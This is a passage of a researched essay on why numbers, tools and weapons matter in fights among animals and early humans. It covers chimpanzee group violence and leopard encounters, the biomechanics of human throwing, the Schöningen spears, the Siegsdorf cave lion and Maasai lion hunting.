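Fights between chimpanzee communities test the effect of numbers more cleanly, because the attackers and their victims have the same bodies and brains. Chimpanzees seem to judge the odds before they fight. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers played a recording of one strange male's call. In one experiment, parties approached the sound only if they included at least three adult males. In another, parties with three or more males called back, while those with fewer kept quiet.

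Together with mathematical models, these experiments suggest that chimpanzees join a contest when they outnumber their rivals by at least 1.5 to one. Yet two males do not approach a single caller, whom they outnumber two to one, perhaps because they allow for companions who have not called. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons accepted that an analysis of this kind, which used the square law, showed that group size matters, but the analysis had not compared the square law with alternatives in which numbers count for less.

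A chimpanzee community splits into parties that form and dissolve during the day, so even a male from a large community can meet a gang of neighbours when he is nearly alone. Under the square law, seven fighters lose to nine equally good ones who fight together. If the nine are split into three parties of three, the seven can beat each party in turn and still have between four and five fighters left (√(7² − 3² − 3² − 3²) ≈ 4.7). Under the linear law, the seven would lose either way.

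This may help to explain what happened at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where the largest known community of wild chimpanzees split in two. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 years of observations to trace the split, which began in 2015 and was complete by 2018. Over the next seven years, one group attacked the other 24 times and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. The attackers, the Western group, were the smaller group, with 83 chimpanzees to the Central group's 107, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*.

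The true toll is probably higher. According to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'*, another 14 adolescent or adult Central males who had not seemed ill also disappeared, and researchers have recorded at least two more attacks since the study's data ended in 2024.

Group totals are a poor guide to fighting strength because they include infants and females, and adult males do most of the killing. The Western group could have had more adult males despite being smaller. The only indication of male numbers comes from the blog Bingelt (2026), which describes the Central males as more numerous and says that they never ganged up in return. If so, the Central group lost despite having more fighters.

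A plausible explanation is that the Western males outnumbered their opponents in individual encounters. They chose when to raid, so they could arrive together and catch Central males and mothers in small parties. They may also have been better at staying together. The blog Sciency Thoughts (2026) describes a clique of three males who had spent years together before the split and became the core of the Western group. A party needed at least three males before it would approach a stranger's call.

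Testing this explanation would require comparing the number of males present on each side at each attack. Without those counts, other explanations remain possible, such as bolder leaders or a stronger reason to fight. The Western chimpanzees were not bolder at the start. In June 2015, in the first sign of the split, a Western party heard Central chimpanzees nearby, fell silent and ran, and the Central chimpanzees chased them.

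Each death of an adult male also made the next raid safer. BBC Science Focus' *A massive once-in-500-years chimpanzee civil war has broken out* reports that the Western group has since overtaken its rival. In the only other known split of this kind, at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, one faction killed all six males of the other over four years, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*. Some primatologists doubted that the behaviour at Gombe was natural because people had been feeding the chimpanzees bananas, but nobody fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo.

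### What the winners gain

Killing neighbours can bring lasting dominance as well as safety. Before their group split, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008, 13 of them in an area to the north-east. In 2009 they added 6.4 square kilometres of that area to their territory, enlarging it by 22%.

Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared the three years before this expansion with the three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's risk of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. At the later rates, a female who lived to 50 would raise 7.4 offspring to age three, compared with 2.2 at the earlier rates.

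This is one community before and after one event, so something else may have changed at the same time. Wood and colleagues checked whether fruiting trees had become more common, the most obvious alternative explanation, and found that they had not. They think the females were better fed because they had more land, and that the infants may also have been safer with fewer hostile neighbours. It seems clear that survival improved, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain, with estimates of the earlier risk ranging from 1.5 to 21.5 times the later one. The gains did not depend on being cleverer than the chimpanzees that lost the land.

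Large numbers can also harm a group. Sandel suspects that the community's unusual size strained relationships within it and helped to break it up. Its success against its neighbours may therefore have contributed to the later killings.

### Experience in a group fight

A group's strength depends on more than the sum of its members' strength. Green, Thompson and Cant (2022), in *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success*, analysed 90 fights between groups of wild banded mongooses in Uganda to see which differences in the groups' numbers, weights and ages best predicted the winner. These small carnivores live in groups of about 20 adults, and rival groups line up against each other before they bite and wrestle.

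The best predictors were the number of males and the age of the oldest male, and the number of males had the stronger effect. The average age of the males mattered much less. The oldest male was the heaviest in his group only about 20% of the time, but old males had more practice because they had taken part in more fights than anybody else.

Males older than about 11 were more of a liability than a help. The oldest males on winning sides averaged 8.3 years, compared with 10 years in groups that lost despite having the oldest male. This suggests that experience helps until the body fails, but Green and colleagues do not know what the old males do in a fight. The males may fight more skilfully, judge their opponents better or make the others more confident. The researchers also mention that wolf packs with more members past their prime are more likely to win. If experience is the reason, learning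 as well as numbers helps groups win, even among animals we would not expect to out-think their rivals.

### How much thinking coordination takes

The simplest kind of coordination, several fighters attacking one, takes very little thought. Santarlasci and colleagues modeled their ant battles with equations borrowed from chemistry, in which ants meet at random, stick together and separate like molecules. The model included no strategy, but it still allowed for groups of two or three *neglectus* attacking one *paralienus*.

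Natural selection can give ants effective battle tactics that no ant has to understand. *Battles among Ants Resemble Human Warfare*, in Scientific American, describes a species in which small workers do most of the dying at the front, which spares larger workers, some of them 500 times as heavy. Human armies have used conscripts to spare elite troops in the same way.

Judging the odds is not limited to clever animals either. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons cite research showing that ants and lionesses take relative numbers into account and hold back when their side is much smaller. An ant colony can also send out a larger army than any chimpanzee community. This is a problem for the idea that numbers are merely a product of intelligence.

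Lymbery and colleagues explain that ant workers are sterile, so their evolutionary future depends on the colony, and a worker that dies for it loses little. This advantage doesn't depend on intelligence. A chimpanzee can have its own offspring and often fights beside animals that are not relatives. Any male who stays at the back still shares the land that the others win. Lemoine and colleagues think that chimpanzees overcome this problem through long-standing friendships, which require them to recognize each other and remember who has helped. That probably takes a fair amount of intelligence.

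Adapting a plan to the situation also takes intelligence. *Chimpanzees make tactical use of high elevation in territorial contexts* describes chimpanzees using high ground near their rivals, and argues that coordinated decisions to reduce risk require demanding cognitive abilities. *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution* makes a similar case for group contests in general, where an animal may have to keep track of several opponents with different identities. Ants show that animals can fight in groups without these abilities. Intelligence seems to matter more for deciding when and where to fight, and for keeping unrelated fighters together.

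Humans differ most from other mammals in how many individuals can act together. *Human group size puzzle* gives maximum group sizes, even in times of violence between groups, of about 20 for hyenas, 200 for chimpanzees and a couple of hundred for baboons, and only some of those animals take part in a fight. Humans regularly hunt and wage war in much larger groups. They can also cooperate with people they have just met on a task none of them has tried before. A hundred strangers facing a gorilla could agree within a few minutes on who would hold each limb. An ant colony could not change its method that quickly, but ants would be much less likely than people to run away.

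## How apes and monkeys use tools as weapons

Ants win battles with huge numbers and very little thought, whereas chimpanzees can plan and make tools, which they sometimes use on other animals. If intelligence and a few simple tools were enough to dominate large predators, we would expect chimpanzees to have made some progress toward doing so.

### Hunting bushbabies at Fongoli

Chimpanzees at Fongoli, in the dry savannah of south-eastern Senegal, hunt with sticks. Pruetz, Bertolani and colleagues recorded 308 of these hunts in ten years and knew of no other non-human population that regularly hunts vertebrates with tools (*New evidence on the tool-assisted hunting exhibited by chimpanzees*, 2015).

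Fongoli chimpanzees use sticks to hunt bushbabies, small nocturnal primates that spend the day asleep in hollow trunks or branches. A chimpanzee modifies the end of a branch and jabs it into the hollow, hard enough that observers often hear the hunt before they see it. If this wounds the bushbaby or drives it out, the chimpanzee grabs it. The stick also keeps the hunter's fingers out of the hole, which is presumably an advantage because the chimpanzees dislike being bitten by bushbabies.

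Only 7.5% of the hunts succeeded, so the community caught about 23 bushbabies this way in ten years. But that rate includes a lot of practice by the young. Infants and juveniles never caught anything and adolescents hardly ever did, while adults succeeded about one time in five (22% for males and 20% for females).

Females made 175 of the hunts and males 130, even though males made up 61% of the average party on hunting days. The youngest animals account for nearly all of this gap. Infant and juvenile females hunted 62 times and males of the same ages only 20 times, whereas among adolescents and adults each sex hunted 110 times. Since there were more males around, the older females probably hunted more often per head. Pruetz and colleagues also think they missed some hunts by females, because they followed only adult males closely, to avoid making mothers easier targets for poachers who sell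 infants as pets.

Among the Fongoli chimpanzees, hunting with sticks mainly changes who gets meat. Males made 70% of all captures, counting hunts with and without tools, and they took most of the monkeys, which a hunter has to chase. Bushbabies made up 75% of the females' catch but only 47% of the males'. Pruetz and colleagues argue that the tool lets individuals who are unlikely to run down larger prey get meat. It also helps that theft followed only about 5% of captures at Fongoli, compared with an average of 25% elsewhere. The most successful hunter was the oldest and lowest-ranking adult male.

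So a tool can partly make up for a lack of strength or speed, at least against an animal small enough to hold in one hand. The largest prey the Fongoli chimpanzees caught by any method was a bushbuck fawn.

### Sticks against a live leopard

Apes and monkeys mostly use whatever is lying nearby as weapons against dangerous animals. *The Use of Wooden Clubs and Throwing Sticks among Recent Foragers* (Hrnčíř, 2023) found clubs in nearly all the human foraging societies it surveyed, and also reviewed how other primates use weapons. Wild chimpanzees have thrown sticks and other objects at people, baboons, leopards and lions, and have clubbed leopards and snakes. White-faced capuchin monkeys have clubbed a venomous snake with a branch. Wild bonobos once cornered a duiker, a small antelope, and hit it with branches, but played with it rather than killing it.

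Most of these reports describe rare events. A comparison of nine African sites found that chimpanzees at every site drag large branches to impress others, but only some groups hit anyone with them.

Boesch describes chimpanzees clubbing a live leopard. On 6 March 1989, seven Taï chimpanzees chased an adult female leopard into a deep, narrow hole under a fallen tree. They stayed around the entrance for about two hours. Some groomed each other, and mothers brought their young up for a safe look at her. On seven occasions a chimpanzee picked up a piece of fallen branch and hit or stabbed at her with it, up to 11 times in a row. She swiped at the hand holding the club rather than at the club, which made Boesch think she had met such weapons before. When she came forward, at least three adults rushed at her and forced her back. The chimpanzees eventually left, and the leopard left 11 minutes later.

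Boesch thinks the chimpanzees meant to hurt the leopard and that the low entrance kept them from swinging properly, but he could not tell whether such a stick can injure a leopard. It is also hard to show that the sticks made any difference, because the rushing adults kept the leopard in the hole and Taï chimpanzees often chase leopards away without weapons. In September 1989 two young, low-ranking males did so on their own. The siege evidently did not make the forest safe, since a leopard killed nine-year-old Tina two days later, though nobody knows whether it was the same one.

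Boesch suggests that chimpanzees could do better against leopards by using weapons every time they go after one, until leopards learned to fear them. At present, objects seem to work mainly as a threat. Hrnčíř notes that chimpanzees intimidate others very effectively by waving sticks and throwing stones, but prefer to bite, hit and stamp in a serious fight. Intimidation can be very useful within a group. At Gombe, a male called Mike began rolling a large can in front of him during his displays and soon became the dominant male, with much less fighting than usual. A leopard hunting a chimpanzee may be harder to intimidate, especially if it attacks before the chimpanzees have picked up sticks.

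### Kortlandt's stuffed leopards

Two decades before Boesch's observations, the Dutch zoologist Adriaan Kortlandt tested how chimpanzees fight leopards by showing them stuffed ones. He summarised his early results in *More on Tool Use Among Primates*, in a reply to his critics Washburn and Dolhinow (1967).

In six trials, large groups of wild forest chimpanzees threatened a stuffed leopard with sticks and small trees but never hit it. Three adults from the savannah, caught when almost grown, chose only very big sticks and hit the leopard four times. Half-grown chimpanzees born in a zoo, who had never seen a large cat, began using objects as threats almost as soon as they saw a leopard or a young tiger, but their aim was extremely poor. Kortlandt concluded that the response is instinctive but that chimpanzees have to learn to aim.

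He therefore predicted that wild savannah chimpanzees in a large group would use sticks as real weapons. Time's *Behavioral Research* describes the test, which his team carried out in Guinea with a stuffed leopard whose head and tail were moved by a windscreen-wiper mechanism. When the team pulled the leopard into view, about 30 chimpanzees attacked it for 20 minutes. They threw things with great accuracy, stripped branches of twigs and leaves, and ran upright while swinging them. A group from the rain forest made threatening noises but did not attack. *Research History and Conservation Status of Chimpanzees at Bossou, Guinea* (Yamakoshi, Takemoto and colleagues, 1999) also reports that chimpanzees threw branches and used sticks as clubs in the Dutch team's experiments there.

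Kortlandt's explanation was that the ancestors of chimpanzees had lived on open plains and fought predators with crude weapons, until human ancestors with spears drove them into the forest, where they largely lost the habit. The evidence is thin. The savannah chimpanzees in the comparison were three captives and, in Time's account, one wild group, and groups can differ for many reasons besides habitat. The Taï chimpanzees are also a problem for the theory, because they live in dense forest and still clubbed a live leopard.

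Washburn and Dolhinow made a more basic objection, that it is confusing to call a branch or stone a weapon when an ape uses it to threaten. They argued that a threatening ape is trying to look large, fierce and noisy, and the object helps with that whether or not it hits anything. If hitting is not the purpose, natural selection would not favour better aim or better clubs, which would explain why effective weapons did not evolve in other primates.

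The same argument may explain how weapon use began. Throwing a stone can work as a threat even if the stone misses, so the habit could have started before animals were skilled at it. Washburn and Dolhinow suggest that occasional hits, which worked even better, could have led to real clubs and accurate throwing over many thousands of years.

Kortlandt answered that there is no sharp boundary between threatening and fighting, and that both happen when an ape is torn between fear and aggression. This seems to fit the Taï siege, where the same animals threatened the leopard and tried to stab her. But whatever the chimpanzees intended, no leopard or lion in any of these accounts was visibly injured by a stick or stone. Chimpanzees did land some heavy blows on the stuffed leopards, but these could not hit back. A chimpanzee has to come within reach of a real leopard's claws to club it in the open.

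### From a stick to a spear

The most obvious difference between a chimpanzee's stick and a hunter's spear is hafting, which means fixing a point to a shaft, but it is probably not the most important difference, since a sharpened pole without a stone tip is still a spear. Chimpanzees don't haft, and they have trouble even with the stone flakes from which people made points. In *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*, chimpanzees at a wildlife orphanage and a zoo had a stone to break, hammers to break it with, and boxes of food that they could open only with a cutting tool, but they did not make or use flakes.

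Throwing matters more, because it allows an animal to hurt a leopard from outside its reach. Washburn and Dolhinow point out that a chimpanzee's shoulder allows it to throw overhand, which most monkeys cannot do because their bodies are built for walking on four legs. But chimpanzees seem to lack practice at hitting things. Kortlandt found that zoo apes became good at aiming only if they had plenty of space. Some wild chimpanzees repeatedly throw stones, but at trees. Buys, van Loon and Puijk studied one such population in *New observations on chimpanzee accumulative stone throwing in Boé, Guinea Bissau* (2023). Nobody knows what the behaviour is for. *Observations of Chimpanzee Stone Throwing* (2021) mentions communication, male display and symbolism as possibilities, none of which requires the accuracy needed to hit a moving leopard.

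A hunter also brings the spear along, whereas chimpanzees usually pick up a stick where they need it. Taï chimpanzees generally carry their wooden nut-cracking clubs less than 20 metres, according to Hrnčíř, although they carry stone hammers up to 500 metres.

Chimpanzees can, however, think ahead. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023) analysed about 25 hours of video from cameras at termite nests in the Republic of Congo in *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*. The chimpanzees there fish for termites with plant stems, fraying one end into a brush. At an underground nest, they first need a stout stick to punch a hole. The chimpanzees brought 190 of the 239 fishing stems with them. They usually found stout sticks already at the nest, since these last for weeks or months, but on seven occasions they arrived with both tools. They never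 brought a stout stick to a nest above ground, where it would have been no use.

Musgrave and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees were planning to visit a particular kind of nest. The cameras covered only a small area, so some chimpanzees may have seen the nest before they looked for a stem. They may also have been hungry already, which would require simpler planning than preparing for a future need. Experiments on whether captive apes prepare for future needs have had mixed results. Apes saved tools for more than 14 hours in one experiment, but in another they made fewer than two tools on average for a task that required at least eight.

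*Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* describes a zoo chimpanzee who prepared weapons by breaking pieces off the concrete in his enclosure to throw at visitors. At first he made aggressive displays before throwing, and three times in a row the guide moved the group back in time. When the visitors returned about three hours later, he walked calmly towards them with two pieces in his hand, stopped to bite an apple, and threw the concrete when they were in range. This is impressive for a chimpanzee, but he was a single captive animal and the visitors were not predators.

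Skills also have to pass from one animal to another. In the termite study, juveniles got 8 of their 46 fishing stems from other chimpanzees, and mothers sometimes hand tools to their offspring. All young chimpanzees at the site can fish for termites before they are three, but they don't master using two tools in sequence until adolescence. Giving a youngster a good tool probably helps it learn, though a person does much more when showing a child how to hold and throw a spear. A young chimpanzee may have few chances even to watch an adult club a leopard.

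Chimpanzees can also improve a technique. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, a review, describes a puzzle-box experiment in which nine chimpanzees gave up a familiar method once it had become much less efficient than another they had seen. They later combined parts of both methods into a better one. But a spear is the result of many such improvements, each of which others had to copy and keep, and there is no sign that any ape weapon developed this way.

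Treves and Palmqvist (2007) argue that pointed sticks, stones and firebrands may help people drive carnivores off a carcass, but are wholly inadequate for defence against large carnivores that attack by surprise or in a pack. Leopards, lions and tigers killed thousands of people in the twentieth century, even though people had much better weapons by then.

Considerable intelligence and some use of tools are therefore not enough to dominate large predators. Limited intelligence may well be why chimpanzees don't make stone flakes, but it is a less convincing explanation of why they don't carry clubs. An animal that chooses the right stick for a particular kind of termite nest could probably also grasp that a club is useful against leopards. But leopards, unlike termite nests, move around and can turn up at any time, so a chimpanzee would have to carry the club all day, and it needs its hands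 for walking. Darwin, whom Isaac (1987) quotes, thought that standing upright would have made our ancestors better able to defend themselves with stones or clubs.

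## How human weapons make up for a weaker body

A club would be worth carrying all day only if it could stop a leopard, and clubs are among the weaker weapons people use. Weapons can help a weak fighter by concentrating force. A push with an open hand only shoves a lion, but the same push behind a sharp point can pierce its skin. Claws and teeth also concentrate force, so a sharp point only gives people something lions are born with. Reach is a bigger change, because a person with a two-metre spear can hurt a lion from beyond the reach of its paws, and a thrown spear or an arrow can wound it before it arrives. Traps and poison can kill an animal when the hunter isn't there.

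A club adds some weight and reach to a blow, but it is blunt. In the 57 foraging societies that Hrnčíř surveyed, people used clubs mostly on each other. Hunters in 27 of them also used clubs on land animals, but only the San of southern Africa relied on clubs as one of their main hunting weapons, for instance against mongooses. Most of the animals they clubbed across these societies weighed less than about 113 kg, and hunters often cut off an animal's escape first or crept up on sleeping seals.

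These people were as intelligent as spear hunters and also had companions to help them. They had little reason to try a club on a buffalo because they owned better weapons, but their choice is still evidence that a club is a poor weapon for killing large animals. Making a club takes little planning, since any fallen branch will do, although some makers in Fiji spent years shaping one from the roots of a growing tree.

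### Spears and the animal's own weight

A simple thrusting spear is a pole with a sharp end. Somebody has to choose a straight piece of wood, sharpen it and have it ready before the animal appears. Using the spear also requires a suitable body. A human thumb is long enough to clamp a shaft firmly against the fingers, whereas chimpanzees have long fingers and short thumbs. Standing upright frees both arms and lets the legs and trunk add force to the thrust.

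Byram, Lightfoot and Sunseri (2024), in *Clovis points and foreshafts under braced weapon compression*, estimated the energy involved in different uses of a spear. Kinetic energy is half an object's mass times the square of its speed.

| Action | Moving mass | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a spear by hand | 0.8 kg | 16 m/s | 102 joules |
| Throwing a dart with a spear-thrower (a rod that lengthens the arm) | 0.3 kg | 34 m/s | 173 joules |
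| Thrusting a spear | 65 kg | 4.5 m/s | 660 joules |
| A sabre-toothed cat leaping onto a fixed spear | 200 kg | 9 m/s | 8,100 joules |

The figure for thrusting is generous, because it is calculated as if the hunter's whole body moved with the spear. Even so, all of these energies are large compared with the energy needed to pierce skin. Byram and colleagues also dropped weights onto copies of Clovis points, which people made from stone in North America about 13,000 years ago. Sharp copies pierced wet cowhide with 8 joules or less, but a somewhat blunted one needed up to 26.

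The largest figure by far is for a spear whose butt the hunter plants in the ground, with the tip pointed at the animal, which impales itself as it attacks. A 180 kg lion leaping at 9 metres per second would bring about 7,300 joules to the point, 11 times as much as a person's thrust. A heavier animal hits the point harder, so the size that wins most fights between animals is a disadvantage here.

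Byram and colleagues collected accounts from several continents of hunters bracing a spear against the ground to meet an attacking animal. In the Yukon, Han hunters imitated a raven to make a grizzly bear expect a dead moose. When the bear sprang, the hunter aimed the point at the base of its throat and shoved the butt into the ground. Jaguar hunters in South America crouched behind a spear set at about 45 degrees and rolled aside as the cat landed on it. Many European bear and boar spears had a crossbar to stop the animal from sliding up the shaft and reaching the hunter.

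Hunting this way takes good timing, a lot of nerve and correctly predicting what the animal will do, rather than unusual strength. But the accounts come from travellers, ethnographers and even painters, and we probably hear less about the hunters who got the timing wrong.

### A body that can throw

A thrown spear carries less energy than a thrust one, but the thrower can stay out of reach. Chimpanzees are stronger than people for their weight but far worse at throwing. They throw at only about 20 miles per hour, with poor aim (Anchorage Daily News, 2013), while professional baseball pitchers reach 90 to 100 (KCUR, 2013). Pitchers are not typical people, but GW Today's *Researchers Unwind the Evolution of Throwing* reports that even a 12-year-old boy throws about three times as fast as a chimpanzee. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the same stone would land with about nine times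 as much energy if the boy threw it.

In 2013, Roach, Venkadesan and colleagues put reflective markers on 20 Harvard athletes, many of them baseball players, filmed them throwing with 3-D cameras and modelled how each part of the body moved. In *Elastic energy storage in the shoulder and the evolution of high-speed throwing*, they proposed that the ligaments and tendons crossing the shoulder stretch and store energy as the arm goes back, then spring back and help drive the arm forward, rather like a slingshot. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, a review, explains that the shoulder also takes up energy from the trunk and sends it down the arm, so that the object can accelerate most just as it leaves the hand. Apes, by contrast, usually throw underarm.

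*Energy flow in men's javelin throw and its relationship to joint load* found that energy mostly passes through the joints of the upper arm when men throw a javelin, as it does in baseball. But the researchers could not tell whether the small amounts of energy added at the joints came from stretched tissue or directly from muscle.

Part of the gap between people and chimpanzees must also come from practice, which chimpanzees lack. *Shoulder Complex Dysfunction Through an Evolutionary Lens*, a clinical review, stresses how little the human shoulder differs from those of primates that hang from branches. A small difference in shape could still matter a great deal at high speed, but no experiment has given apes and people the same amount of practice.

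It is harder to say when hominins became good at throwing. According to Harvard University's *Press Release* (2013), the necessary features first appear together about two million years ago in *Homo erectus*, an early human species, around the time hunting intensified. Other researchers doubted that *Homo erectus* could throw well, because it seemed to have narrow shoulders and little twist in the upper arm bone.

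*Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* defends the earlier date. It points out that the evidence about twist comes from a single immature skeleton, and that shoulder width is unrelated to how well people throw. But it accepts that *Homo erectus* had less twist than people today, and that nobody knows how much this affected its throwing.

The date bears on whether intelligence is the ultimate cause of human power, because hominin brains two million years ago were still much smaller than ours. The Harvard researchers suggest that throwing helped early hunters, and that a better diet from hunting then allowed larger brains to evolve. If they are right, throwing well was partly a cause of human intelligence rather than a product of it. But no known spear is anywhere near two million years old, so the first good throwers may have had only stones and sticks.

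Throwing a spear well also takes some reasoning. Someone who thrusts a spear can feel it go in, but a thrower can't. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* argues that the thrower has to work out what the spear did from how the animal behaves after it is hit.

### Bows, traps, fire and guns

An archer bends a bow slowly, and the bow releases the stored energy all at once, somewhat as the shoulder does in a throw. An archer can therefore shoot a fast arrow without a good throwing arm, and can do so from a hiding place, though drawing a strong bow still takes muscle and hitting anything takes practice. Making a bow takes more planning than making a spear, because the bow, string and arrow only work together. Poison lets even a light arrow kill a large animal, if the hunter knows how to prepare the poison and can follow the animal until it collapses.

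Traps need the least strength and probably the most foresight, since the hunter has to predict where an animal will walk. They don't always keep the hunter safe, though. *Attitudes, practices, and zoonoses awareness of community members*, a survey of people in the bushmeat trade in northern Uganda, asked hunters how often they got hurt, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (every time). Trapping averaged 2.2 and spear hunting 1.9. Trapping presumably scored higher because someone has to go back to the snare, where a buffalo may still be alive. The hunters reported the most wounds from butchering, where the danger comes from the knives.

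Fire needs hardly any strength either. It can keep predators away from sleeping people, which a spear cannot do, but somebody has to gather enough wood and stay awake to tend it. Guns take the least strength to use but depend the most on other people's work, because hardly anyone who owns a gun could make one. Early guns were also unreliable. In the nineteenth century, Russian bear hunters who carried a spear and a gun often used the spear first and kept the gun as a backup.

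### What the Schöningen hunters planned

The best evidence of planning with early spears comes from an opencast coal mine at Schöningen in northern Germany. *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior* (Hutson, Bittmann and colleagues, 2025) describes nine spears, a lance and six double-pointed sticks found among about 1,500 pieces of worked flint and the butchered remains of more than 50 horses. No older complete wooden hunting weapons are known.

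The hunters repeatedly ambushed horses on a lakeshore and killed whole family groups. They armed themselves before the horses came to the water, bringing most of their stone tools ready-made, and resharpened the tools on the spot.

Earlier researchers put the spears at about 400,000 years old, and later ones at about 300,000. They relied on other layers in the mine and on matching the sequence of layers to known ice ages. Hutson and colleagues instead tested fossils from the layer with the spears. Animals build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. After death, some of these slowly flip into the mirror-image, right-handed form, so older fossils have a larger right-handed share.

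The main samples were four opercula, the small hard lids that some water snails use to close their shells. Their share of right-handed amino acids was slightly higher than at a nearby site from the last warm period, roughly 125,000 years ago, and much lower than at German sites about 400,000 years old. It was similar to the share at a site in Copenhagen from a warm period between those dates. This puts the spears at about 200,000 years old.

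The sample is small, with only four lids from two spots. Amino acids also flip faster in warm ground, so the comparison works only if the sites had similar temperatures over a very long time. Tests on tiny crustaceans and horse teeth gave compatible results, but Hutson and colleagues call those methods exploratory. But an ice sheet left debris on top of the layers at Schöningen, so the spears cannot be much younger than this.

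The new date mainly changes who is thought to have made the spears. Researchers had often credited them to *Homo heidelbergensis*, probably the last common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans. If the spears are 200,000 years old, Neanderthals would have made them. This conclusion depends on the date because nobody has found the hunters' bones with the spears.

The evidence of what the hunters did has not changed, but Schöningen no longer looks so far ahead of its time. It belongs with other sites where Neanderthals repeatedly hunted one kind of animal, which Hutson and colleagues think required close cooperation. The broken tip of an older spear, from Clacton in England, is about 400,000 years old, so people may have had spears for a very long time before they regularly hunted in this organised way.

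### The lion at Siegsdorf

Unlike a horse, which usually runs away, a lion may attack. The earliest direct evidence that anyone killed a lion with a spear comes from a nearly complete cave lion skeleton found in 1985 at Siegsdorf in Bavaria. The lion was an old male with very worn teeth that died about 48,000 years ago, when Neanderthals lived in the region. Cut marks on the bones showed that somebody had butchered it, but researchers at first thought that people had found it already dead.

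*First direct evidence of lion hunting* (Russo, Milks and colleagues, 2023) re-examined 54 of the bones and reported a hole in the third right rib. The oval hole is about 13 mm long, 9 mm wide and 4 mm deep, and does not go through the bone. Cracks spread out from it, and splinters of bone are pressed into it, as happens when something strikes fresh bone. The rib had not begun to heal, so the blow came at about the time of death.

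They then considered what else could have made the hole. Lions and hyenas leave smaller and shallower tooth marks. A bite also often marks both sides of a bone, but this rib has no matching mark on the other side. Somebody breaking bones with a stone to get marrow would probably have left more pits and scratches, and in experiments such pits were much smaller than this hole.

That left a weapon as the explanation for the hole. Stone points often make narrow, leaf-shaped holes, while wooden spears make round or oval ones. A statistical comparison with known weapon damage also assigned the hole to a wooden point, but this is weak evidence because the method apparently classified only 45% of known cases correctly. The shape of the hole and the lack of a good alternative are stronger evidence.

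To reconstruct the blow, Russo and colleagues placed a scan of the rib in a digital model of a modern lion and lined up a spear with the hole. The spear would have entered the left side of the belly, passed through the chest and stopped against the inside of the rib, about 66 cm in. If the lion had been standing, the hunter would have had to thrust upwards from below and behind. If it had been lying on its right side, the spear would have come down at an angle of about 20 degrees, which is much easier to imagine. A thrown spear could have entered at the same angle, but a thrust is more likely to go that deep.

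Lions spend much of the day resting on their sides or backs, so the hunters may have crept up on this one from behind. Or they may have wounded it first, since three other ribs and a vertebra have scratches that could come from spears. Russo and colleagues think Neanderthals most likely came across an old lion in poor condition and took the opportunity to kill and eat it.

Russo, Milks and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, replaced a supplementary file that had an error in one table, but did not change the article itself. Abrams, Auguste and colleagues (2025) word the finding a little more cautiously in *Earliest evidence of Neanderthal multifunctional bone tool production*. They call the marks "possible impacts from wooden spears", but agree that the Siegsdorf finds strongly suggest hunting.

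Somebody probably drove a wooden spear into this lion while it was alive. The unhealed hole would look much the same if the lion had been stabbed just after it died, but there is little reason to stab a carcass so deeply. Still, the Siegsdorf evidence comes from one old lion that was probably lying down, and we can't tell from the bones how many people killed it.

### How much the spear does without the party

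Recent lion hunts are better evidence of how many people hunt together. The Maasai, cattle herders in Kenya and Tanzania, traditionally hunt lions with spears. The hunters are mostly warriors aged about 15 to 30, whose main duty is to protect people and cattle. They track the lion, surround it and attack from all sides.

Hazzah, Bath and colleagues (2017), in *From Attitudes to Actions*, interviewed 61 warriors who had killed at least one lion in the previous five years. The warriors had killed an average of two lions each, and one had killed 12. The first man to spear the lion gets a "lion name" for life, so a warrior, unlike the men facing the gorilla, has a reason to go first. But the names don't measure what one man can do alone. The researchers checked every hunt with at least three people who had been there, so a man who had killed a lion alone could not have been in the sample.

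Hunting parties can be large. Africa Geographic describes a line of forty Maasai men marching after a pride after hunters had already speared one of its young lions. When lions attacked livestock near Tarangire National Park in Tanzania, some hunting groups had more than a hundred people. Seven lions died, at least two from spears and three from bullets, and five people were injured, though some may not have been hunters. There don't seem to be good figures on how often spear hunters get hurt. The Maasai traditionally celebrate a kill only if no hunter was injured, which suggests that injuries are a real risk but that parties often avoid them.

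This kind of hunting can affect a whole lion population. On three Maasai ranches in southern Kenya, people speared or poisoned at least 160 lions between 2003 and 2011, according to Hazzah and colleagues, and only about 150 lions lived there in 2015. Poison caused some of those deaths, so spears account for only part of the total.

Warriors may also protect cattle without fighting. Ikanda and Packer (2008), in *Ritual vs. retaliatory killing of African lions in the Ngorongoro Conservation Area*, found that lions most often took cattle from grazing herds tended only by children. Lions can apparently tell warriors from children, according to the University of Minnesota Lion Center's *Managing human-lion conflict*. The lions may be avoiding spears, or just larger and more watchful people. If they have learned to avoid warriors, a single herder benefits from hunts by many others.

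A lone person with a spear can sometimes kill a lion. Some accounts that Byram and colleagues collected describe solitary Maasai who provoked a lion to charge and crouched behind a braced spear. Because these hunters were alone, numbers can't explain their success. But a lone hunter gets only one chance, and if the point slips or the lion comes from the side, the hunter is effectively unarmed.

Companions make such a mistake less likely to be fatal, because they can attack the lion while it is on top of somebody. A group also gains more from spears than from clubs, because longer weapons let more people attack at once. If each man needs a metre of room, only about six can stand in a ring one metre from the lion, but nearly 19 can stand in a ring three metres away. This brings the fight closer to Lanchester's square law.

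The spear seems to be why people can kill a lion at all, and hunting in a group is much of the reason they can do it repeatedly and survive. Their contributions can't be split into percentages, because each makes the other more useful.

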